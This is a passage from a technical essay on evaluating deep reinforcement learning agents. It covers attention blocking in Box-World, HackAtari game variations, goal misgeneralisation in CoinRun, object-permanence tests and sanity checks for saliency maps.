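In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Inductive Biases*, the conference version of the paper, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2019) went further and wrote that the agent's internal representations reflected "the agent's intentions". The attention maps support a weaker claim, that the network links keys to the locks they open. To call this link an intention, we would at least need to know that the agent acts on it.

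### The missing test

An experimenter can test this directly by blocking the link and seeing whether the agent opens the wrong boxes. To block it, the experimenter sets the chosen attention scores to a very large negative number before the softmax converts the scores into weights. The corresponding weights become zero, and the others grow so that the total is still one. Nothing else in the network changes, and the experimenter can run the same level with and without the block.

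It matters which link the experimenter blocks. In the example with two red locks, the link between the red key the agent carries and those locks shows which boxes it can open, but it can open both. To choose between them, the agent needs to know that the blue key inside one box fits a lock elsewhere. If it gets this information through attention, blocking the links between the keys inside boxes and the locks they open should make it choose wrongly at forks, but it should still walk to a red lock without difficulty.

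Suppose an agent chooses correctly at 980 out of 1,000 two-way forks. With its attention links between keys and locks blocked, it chooses correctly at 510, which is close to chance. With an equal number of links to empty floor blocked instead, it chooses correctly at 970. This would be strong evidence that the agent uses the key-lock links to choose boxes. If blocking those links also made it bump into walls, the block would have damaged the network more generally. If it still chose correctly at 970 forks with the key-lock links blocked, either the information travels by another route or the attention pattern has little to do with the choice.

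The experimenter would have to cut the link in every head of every block, since a second head may carry the same information, and would also have to account for neighbouring cells. In *Relational-Grid-World*, Kucuksubasi and Surer (2020) rebuilt the agent for very small Box-World levels and found that it also attended to empty squares around the key. They attribute this to the convolutional filters, which cover more than one pixel and so spread information about the key to the cells beside it. Their agent learned the task, but they compared it with another relational design rather than a convolutional control, so we can't tell from their results whether the original gap would reappear.

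### The same agent in StarCraft

Zambaldi and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent on seven mini-games from the strategy game StarCraft II, where the gap nearly disappears in all but one. The relational agent scored 196 against the control's 187 at collecting minerals, 303 against 295 in one battle and 123 against 120 at building soldiers. Its only clear lead was in another battle, where it scored 736 against 602. The researchers describe the relational agent as equal or better in every game, but in their table the control scored higher at collecting minerals and gas, with 5,055 against 4,906.

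The researchers then took agents trained to control two soldiers and tested them with five. The best relational agent did better than the best control agent, but scores varied widely between training runs, and the effect was smaller in larger networks. The researchers concluded that this question needed more work. The large advantage in Box-World may therefore depend on features of that task, such as the need to connect distant pixels of the same colour.

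### Testing hide-and-seek agents on new tasks

Another approach is to give a trained agent new tasks that call for the ability in question. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents earned rewards only for hiding, finding the other team and staying inside the play area. The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

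The hide-and-seek agents' use of boxes doesn't establish that they understand boxes. They didn't have to find the objects in an image, since their input listed the position and velocity of each visible object. The researchers also thought that watching the agents play was too ambiguous a way to measure ability, so they devised five tests. In each, they compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from random weights and with agents trained to explore by a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The comparison with explorers was important because any agent that has spent a long time moving around a room may learn a new task there faster.

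| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Report how many of six boxes went left or right behind walls | Slightly worse than the explorers |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
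| Construction From Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from random weights, but slower to learn |

Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to transfer easily. They think the agents succeeded on some tests by reusing learned features of the scene, and that the other tests required reusing whole skills. The tests can't confirm this explanation because they measure only how fast and how well an agent learns.

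The researchers repeated the tests with agents saved at each of six stages of training, and the results make the successes harder to interpret. In Lock and Return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first, so memory or navigation probably improved during hide-and-seek. In the two building tests, agents from the first stage, before any fort-building, did about as well as later ones, so skill at moving boxes into forts is unlikely to explain the advantage in Construction From Blueprint. First-stage agents were very good at Object Counting, better than all the other agents tested, but this ability faded in later stages as the agents became more skilled at hide-and-seek.

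In Object Counting, unlike the other tests, the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the agent's memory. A good result would therefore show only that the memory contains the number of hidden boxes.

### Controls for comparing architectures

When a new component raises the score, the first thing to check is which part of it was responsible. Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, checked this for a design that divides part of the network into several smaller networks called "experts". Earlier researchers had credited the design's success in Atari games to the sparse structure that the experts create. Sokar and colleagues varied the number of experts, their width, the depth of the network and the way it assigned inputs to them, and found that a single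 enlarged expert did about as well as several. Most of the gain came from keeping the cells of the convolutional grid as separate vectors instead of joining them into one long list, as the standard design does. They ran each version five times on 20 games, then checked the main findings on 60 games and with a second type of convolutional network.

This is directly relevant to relational agents, which also keep the cells separate. The Box-World control did the same until its max-pooling step. But the StarCraft control concatenated the cells before computing most of its choices, so even the small differences in StarCraft can't be attributed to attention alone.

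The format of the input can also change which method scores best. In *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, Brothers (2025) trained agents on a small version of Box-World and varied only the final step, which combines the cells. Max-pooling gave the best results when the input listed just the objects and the worst when it listed every pixel. Brothers attributes max-pooling's early lead to the gem's colour. The gem is white, which has the highest possible value in every colour channel, and max-pooling selects the highest values. Changing the gem's colour would be an easy check on any Box-World result.

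A comparison also needs several training runs, several tasks and levels that the agent has not seen. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) compared a convolutional agent with an attention agent modelled on the one from 2018. They used ten games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels, and trained each agent ten times on 200 levels per game. On unseen levels, the attention agent had the higher average in seven games and the lower in three. On the training levels, it had the higher average in only three games.

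| Game | Training levels: convolutional | Training levels: attention | Unseen levels: convolutional | Unseen levels: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.73 | 14.42 | 2.35 | 11.32 |
| Heist | 7.41 | 6.46 | 1.98 | 2.62 |
| Maze | 9.26 | 5.78 | 4.69 | 4.88 |
| Chaser | 7.80 | 3.19 | 6.12 | 2.71 |

Heist is the game most like Box-World, because the agent collects coloured keys to open coloured locks. Attention helps there on unseen levels, but far less than in the 2018 experiment. In Maze, the lead of 0.19 on unseen levels is smaller than its standard error of about 0.33, so it could easily be chance. Five of the seven leads and all three deficits exceed two standard errors by the same calculation.

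Horsch and colleagues then added a mask that forces the attention agent to ignore most links between cells. In Dodgeball, this raised its score on unseen levels from 3.85 to 10.95, while the convolutional agent scored 2.19. The effect of "attention" thus depends heavily on the kind of attention. (Their mask is no substitute for the missing test in Box-World, because the agent trains with it and can learn to do without the blocked links.)

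Researchers should also match the resources each agent receives, which they can do in more than one way. In the hide-and-seek study, Baker and colleagues compared attention with a simpler network that had a similar number of weights. The attention agents learned to defend against ramps in fewer games but took slightly more hours, because attention requires more computation. Tuning effort also matters, and Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the settings for each game might narrow the gap between their attention and convolutional agents.

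The comparison should include the simplest rules that could earn a good score. For Box-World, these are a program that takes each key to a random matching lock, and another that also avoids boxes whose contents open nothing. If the second program solves nearly all the levels with short distractor branches, a high score on those levels can't show that an agent plans further ahead than the program does.

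## Changing the task to see what the agent depends on

An agent that scores well is responding to something that predicts reward, but several things may predict reward equally well during training. The most direct way to find out which the agent depends on is to change the task so that they no longer occur together.

The researcher first names the cue that the agent is supposed to use, such as the ball, and looks for anything else that varied with it throughout training. The researcher then builds a version of the task in which the two cues no longer vary together, changing as little else as possible. Before running the agent, the researcher writes down what the agent would do if it used each cue. If both cues would lead to the same action, the test can't show which one the agent uses, even if the new version looks very different from the original.

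Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape. The reward in training didn't favour colour over shape, so only a test like this could show which one the agent had learned.

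### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The shortcut from the invented Pong-like game, watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, also works in real Pong. Atari's program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of over 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

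They discovered the shortcut using agents they had designed to be readable. These agents receive a list of objects, compute relations such as the distance between two of them, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The saliency maps of ordinary convolutional agents did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

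The researchers then altered the game in two ways. In No Enemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In Lazy Enemy, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball. If it returns the ball at height 30 and the ball is heading for height 70, an agent that uses the ball will move to 70, while one that uses the opponent's paddle will stay near 30 and miss. In the ordinary game, the opponent would have followed the ball, and both agents would have ended up in about the right place.

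In No Enemy, both the readable and the convolutional agents fell to the level of random play. The researchers then deleted the opponent from the readable agents' list of objects and retrained them. The new agents could play both the normal game and No Enemy, so the ball is enough to play well, but the original agents had never needed to rely on it.

No Enemy would be fairly weak evidence on its own, because it removes something that was on the screen throughout training, which might disrupt an agent for other reasons. Lazy Enemy keeps every object visible and only puts them in unusual combinations. Recording where the agent moves its paddle would be better still. If the opponent always stood 20 pixels below the ball, an agent that copies it should miss by about 20 pixels each time, whereas an agent disrupted by the unfamiliar image should miss in no particular direction. The Pong results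 are scores, so they can't be used to tell these two kinds of miss apart.

### Easier versions of Atari games

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so researchers who want to alter a game have to edit the console's memory while it runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of such edits. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Some edits are harder to work out. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle.

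Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used HackAtari to test agents on 17 games. Earlier researchers had mostly made games harder, and an agent that fails a harder game may have learned the right thing but not well enough. The 2025 study therefore concentrated on changes that should leave a game as easy as before or make it easier. (The paper gives the number of variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another; its full list has 32.)

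To check that the modified games were no harder, the researchers ran an online study with 15 games and one variation of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of participants. It reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but one passage gives 134.

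People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and played the variations without further training.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
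| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

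IMPALA, which learns from many copies of the game at once and has a more complex network than most of the others, held up best of the six convolutional agents, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. In nine of them, its raw score more than halved. In the tenth, Bowling, its score rose from 45 to 62, but random play earns 90 in that variation.

The researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of random play. With M and R for the agent's score and the random score in the original game, and M′ and R′ for the same scores in the variation, the change in performance is

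change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. DQN, an agent trained by Q-learning, fell from 19 to −15, losing 86% of its margin over random play. IMPALA lost 10% of its margin, while people increased theirs by 55%. But people still lost badly, at −12.2, and DQN's reduced score was about the same as theirs in the original game. These percentages measure how much of its skill a player keeps, which is what matters here, but not who plays better.

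IMPALA's result in Pong also shows that not all deep reinforcement learning agents use the shortcut. The other five convolutional agents scored between −13 and −18 in Lazy Enemy, so they probably relied on the opponent's paddle, while IMPALA seems to have depended on it very little. All six use algorithms published by 2025, and it is not known how agents built in 2026 would do on these variations.

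### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they don't pick out objects, then giving them the objects should help. In *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues used PPO to train agents on each of four kinds of input: the ordinary image, a list of object positions and sizes, an image with everything except the objects blacked out, and an image with a plain block in place of each object.

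| Input | Pong | Pong, lazy opponent | Boxing | Boxing, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 15.4 | −10.2 | 91 | 3 |
| List of objects | 18.2 | −17.6 | 86 | 90 |
| Objects on black | 17.2 | 8.6 | 93 | 45 |
| Plain blocks | 18.6 | 7.2 | 93 | 94 |

The agents given the list or the plain blocks coped with new colours, as expected, because neither input contains colour. In Pong, the agent given the list of objects did worst of all against the lazy opponent. It had perfect information about the ball but still relied on the opponent's paddle. The list gives the paddle's height as a single exact number, which may make this shortcut especially easy to learn.

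In the larger study, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues report a similar pattern. Colour changes had little effect on object-based agents, but most changes to gameplay still caused large falls in performance. The readable decision-tree agents did best, losing less than 30% on nine of the 15 games.

### Unfamiliar input or missing knowledge

The obvious objection to all these tests is that the changed game may differ too much from what the network was trained on. An agent trained on millions of frames of moving traffic has never received four frames in a row in which every car stands still. If it then fails to cross the road, its early layers may be producing meaningless numbers, even if it represents the cars perfectly well in the ordinary game.

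If people find the simplified version easier, the agent probably isn't failing because the task is harder, but it may still be failing because the input is unfamiliar. A street of parked cars is easy for a person partly because people have seen parked cars. For a network that hasn't, the easier game may be further from anything in its training than a harder game with faster traffic would be.

The comparison with people is also uneven. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. They always played the original first, so some of their improvement may come from practice. For Freeway, they also read on the study's instruction page that the cars had stopped. These differences make the human scores a poor measure of how much of its score an agent should keep, but they don't explain how an agent falls from 99 to −1 when its boxer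 changes colour.

*HackAtari* includes a control in which new agents train on the variation itself. PPO agents trained on the original Pong scored −12.6 against the lazy opponent, while PPO agents trained against it scored 18.1. The picture therefore contains enough information for this kind of network to play well. In Kangaroo, however, agents trained without monkeys and coconuts also scored 0.

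The score of 0 on Kangaroo is therefore weak evidence about whether agents reason about objects. In the original game, agents earn most of their points by punching monkeys on the bottom floor and seldom climb to the joey, the baby kangaroo they are meant to rescue. Without the monkeys, an agent learning from scratch may never reach the joey by chance, and so never learn that reaching it earns points. Such an agent could score 0 even if it recognised every object on the screen.

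A fall in score is thus compatible with at least three different states of the agent. Take a Pong agent that loses to the lazy opponent:

| Possible explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| The agent has no information about the ball's height apart from the opponent's paddle | A probe fails to find the ball's height whenever the ball and paddle are at different heights |
| It has the information but chooses its moves by the opponent's paddle | It moves smoothly to the wrong height, and the error follows the opponent |
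| It uses the ball in normal games, but the new picture disrupts it | It plays erratically, and an equally unusual but irrelevant change also hurts it |

An agent may lack a representation of the ball's height, have one but not use it, or use one that fails to generalise. People who say that an agent "doesn't understand the ball" often don't distinguish between these three explanations. The evidence on Pong fits the second best, but it comes from the decision trees of the readable agents. The first explanation remains possible for the convolutional agents.

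Colour changes call for similar caution. The PPO agent in Boxing received greyscale images, so turning its boxer red changed the boxer's brightness. The collapse in performance suggests that the agent located its boxer partly by brightness. Relying on brightness is fragile, but it is still a way to locate the boxer, and it worked throughout training.

### The coin in CoinRun

A test is more convincing when the agent keeps playing well but pursues the wrong goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that happens to allow such a test. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, but an agent that learns to go right earns exactly as much as one that learns to go to the coin.

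Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles. Unfamiliar input doesn't explain this behaviour well, because the agents coped with everything except the coin. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation, in contrast to a capability failure, where an agent gets stuck or dies.

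An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin may have had a small effect on them. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how misleading the score alone can be as evidence that an agent is looking for coins. Its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points might only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

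The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right or to go to the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

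The researchers compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In the levels with the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the agent moved past it. So the policy favoured going right, while the value function favoured being at the wall. A claim about what "the agent" depends on should therefore state which output it is about.

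More varied training largely fixed the problem. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at going to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the original experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. The network could evidently learn to seek coins, but the first agents' training hadn't required it. Those agents' route through the level can't show whether they had any internal representation of the coin.

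A human usually has to judge whether an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal or is lost, but Langosco and colleagues also tried to calculate this. In a small grid world, they compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy. The calculated probability that the agent was heading for a square was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

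### Objects that go out of sight

The object was visible in all the tests so far, but the experimenter has to hide it to find out whether an agent treats it as something that lasts. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) defines an agent as having object permanence if it acts as though objects continue to exist when it can't perceive them. The study also includes artificial "fraudster" agents, whose behaviour can look like object permanence but isn't, and a good set of tests has to detect them.

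Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena in which the agent collects green and yellow balls. They adapted three tasks from experiments with apes and chicks:

- **Cups:** the ball falls into one of three enclosures, and the agent has to climb the right ramp, with no way back out.
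- **Grid:** the ball falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and the agent has to drop into the same hole.
- **Chick:** the ball rolls to one side and ends up behind a wall. In some versions the lights go out halfway, so the agent has to work out where the ball went.

An agent could solve the first two by going to where it last saw the ball, without understanding that the ball is still there, but that strategy fails in the blackout. The agent could also solve many of the chick tasks by always going behind the largest wall, but the cups have equal walls and the grid has none. Using all three makes it hard for an agent to succeed on all of them with a single trick.

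Each task also has a control version with nearly the same layout, but the ball stays visible. This addresses much of the objection about unfamiliar input, because an agent that can't handle ramps or holes will fail both versions. The researchers tested five agents trained with PPO and five trained with Dreamer-v3, a model-based method that learns to predict future states. They compared these agents with random agents, 30 children aged four to seven, and a program that moves towards any visible ball, avoids danger and steers round walls but has no memory.

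The table shows the percentage of tasks each passed. Dreamer 1 trained only on basic tasks such as walking round a wall, while Dreamer 3 also trained on all the control tasks.

| | Cups: visible | Cups: hidden | Grid: visible | Grid: hidden | Chick: visible | Chick: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Program without memory | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
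| Dreamer 1 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer 3 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Children did about as well whether or not they could see the ball. The program without memory passed 49% of the hidden chick tasks, presumably because walking round walls often brings the ball back into view. Dreamer 3's 21% on those tasks is therefore no evidence of object permanence, even though it is well above chance.

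The cup tasks are not evidence about the Dreamer agents' object permanence, because the agents failed them even when the ball was visible. The grid tasks are more informative. Dreamer 3 passed 70% of the visible versions and 6% of the hidden ones, but its training exaggerates the gap because it included the visible versions and not the hidden ones. Dreamer 1 had trained on neither and still fell from 44% to 4%. Another Dreamer agent, whose training included 300 of the hidden tasks, passed only 6% of the hidden grid tasks.

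These agents trained for 2 million to 10 million steps, compared with 250 million for the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied. Several did worse than random agents even on the basic tasks. Dreamer 3 passed 18% of those tasks, while random play passed 34%. Voudouris and colleagues therefore limit their negative conclusion to the settings and training they used. An agent trained for longer might pass the same tests, but it would still need to outscore the program without memory.

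## Saliency maps and how to test what they suggest

Changing the task is useful only if researchers already suspect a particular cue. To find one, they often use a saliency map, which requires only a game frame and the trained network. But methods differ in how they measure the effect of each part of the input, and people often infer more from the bright regions than the calculation supports.

### Four ways to compute a map

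A gradient map shows how fast the output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. For the output 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first is six times as salient. In a deep network the gradient differs from frame to frame, but one backward pass computes it for every pixel. The method assumes that the effect of a tiny change shows how much a pixel matters, which can be false when the output has levelled off. If the agent is already certain that it should move up, dimming the ball slightly may change nothing, even though the agent needs to see the ball to play.

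Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, also object that following the gradient usually produces pictures that look nothing like a real frame. Instead, they blur one small region at a time and measure how much the agent's output changes. This assumes that blurring removes information about the region without adding any.

Object masking covers a whole object with the background colour and records the change in the agent's Q-values. The software finds the objects by comparing the frame with stored pictures of them, so the researcher has to choose the objects in advance. The method can't reveal that an agent relies on anything else, such as the gap between two objects.

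Layer-wise relevance propagation produces a map without altering the image. It treats the network's output as an amount of "relevance" and passes it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. At each step, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, according to their contributions (activation times weight). Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and receives contributions of 2, 1 and −1. Under the rule that Beylier and colleagues use for Atari games, inputs with negative contributions receive no relevance, so the three inputs receive 4, 2 and 0. Under the rule they use for a simulated arm, the inputs receive 8, 4 and −6. Both sets add up to 6, but they would produce different maps. Using the method means assuming that the chosen rule divides relevance in a meaningful way.

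### A blurred ball in numbers

To blur the region around a point, Greydanus and colleagues mix the frame I with a blurred copy of it, A:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The mask M is largest at the chosen point and fades with distance. If it is 1 at the centre, it is 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away. For a white ball of 2 × 2 pixels on a black background, their settings reduce the brightness from 1 to about 0.07 at the centre of the mask. The saliency of the point is half the squared change in output:

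S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here u is the list of logits, the numbers that softmax converts into action probabilities. For the value function, the formula is half the squared change in the estimate. The researchers repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80 × 80 frame. They then stretch the result to the size of the screen.

The table gives invented logits for one frame of Pong.

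| Frame | Up | Stay | Down | Probability of "up" | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.79 | |
| Ball blurred | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Score display blurred | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.79 | 1.50 |

Blurring the ball changes the logits by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, so its saliency, which is half the sum of the squared changes, is 0.42. Blurring the score display raises all three logits by 1, so its saliency is 1.50. The score display is therefore more than three times as salient as the ball, although blurring it has no effect on the agent's choice, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which stay the same.

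### Frames that the game cannot produce

The ball in Pong is always a sharp rectangle, so blurring it gives the agent unfamiliar input, the same problem that altering the game raises. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* calls a blur a distortion because it changes the pixels but not the state of the game. Covering a region with a grey square causes a similar problem because the square adds its own edges and colour.

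The type of change made to a frame can greatly affect the results. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, hid whole frames and then uncovered them 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If a map is accurate, the agent's output should recover quickly. In Pac-Man, when the frame was hidden in black, maps made by covering squares in black scored 3.08 on recovery of the Q-value and random maps scored 0.53. When random noise hid the frame, the same maps scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. This suggests that a map made with black squares mainly shows where the agent is sensitive to black squares. The scores varied widely between frames, but none of the methods did well on every version of the test.

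Blurring one place at a time can also miss information that the agent has from elsewhere. Greydanus and colleagues found that as the ball approached their Pong agent, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They suggested that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by repeating a precise series of actions. However, their agent had a memory and they blurred only the current frame, so the agent may have remembered the ball's position and speed. Changing the ball's direction in mid-flight could separate these explanations. An agent that repeats a fixed series of actions will miss, while one that tracks the ball should adjust.

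### Checking the method itself

Researchers can check a saliency method by using it on an agent that they already know relies on a particular cue. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's moves, with the expert's most likely move encoded in "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. Control agents saw random hint pixels. The two groups looked the same in play, but their saliency maps clearly differed. After watching videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 48% of 31 students thought the agent with useful hints had the more robust strategy. With the maps added, 26% did, and 58% chose the control agent. The method can therefore find a cue like this one, though hint pixels are an unusually easy case because they give the answer directly and sit apart from everything else.

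Another check is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an edge detector, a program that simply marks outlines, produces pictures much like some saliency maps without using the network at all. In their check, the researcher

- computes the map for the trained network,
- replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers and computes the map again,
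- does the same with each earlier layer in turn, until the whole network is random, and
- measures how similar each new map is to the original.

A saliency map that hardly changes when the network's layers are randomised can't explain what the network learned. In tests on image classifiers, gradient maps changed as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, stayed almost the same. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. A viewer could easily have thought the map was unchanged, even though its positive and negative values were scrambled.

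Huber and colleagues ran this check on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 frames from each. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer, which affects the agent's choice most directly. Replacing the blurs with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on that layer. Huber and colleagues think the original formula picks up general changes across all actions, like the one in the invented example above. SARFA, an alternative, starts from the fall in the chosen action's softmax probability, which would be zero for the score display in that example.

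They also found that most methods regularly highlighted the game score, while none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The score is a good guide to how well the game is going but is often little help in choosing the best action. A Q-value combines both kinds of information, so a map of Q-values may be bright in places that don't influence the agent's choice between actions.

The randomisation check remains in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but whether a method passes can depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on specially built tasks in which each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Even a clear pass is weak evidence that the agent uses the bright region, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights.

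### Forty-six claims and three experiments

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46, researchers treated bright regions as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

Two of the three claims came from researchers who changed the game. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet next to the route, and the agent ignored it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent failed because it kept shooting from the left. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen was low. The researchers who made this claim watched more games and found that suffocation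 was the agent's main cause of death.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One held that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Nobody could say what observation would prove this wrong without first deciding what misunderstanding would look like in the agent's behaviour. To avoid such claims, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* recommends a template:

{a set of concepts} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

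To fill in the last blank, the researcher has to name something observable. They can then change the state of the game, not just its pixels, and see whether the prediction holds. Saulières, reviewing more than 250 papers published up to 2024, notes that the field still has relatively few methods for finding what would have to change for an agent to act differently.

### Three claims about Breakout and Amidar

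The paper that introduced the template tests it on agents trained with A2C. It uses ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object, and includes gradient, blur and object-masking maps for each game.

In Breakout, good players often knock a tunnel through the bricks so the ball bounces around behind the wall. The saliency map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and send the ball towards it. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still didn't reappear. Saliency at the tunnel seems to depend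 heavily on where the tunnel is.

This is good evidence against a general tunnel detector, but the researchers didn't measure where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim at tunnels on both sides even if its saliency pattern differs between them, so the test doesn't settle the last part of the claim, which is about behaviour.

The other two claims were about Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers proposed that the agent used the score to guide its route, since a given score might always occur at the same point in the game. They altered the displayed score in four ways and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. The table shows the correlation between changes in the agent's reward and changes in the saliency of the score display. A correlation of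 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | not given |
| Becomes a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Stays fixed | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

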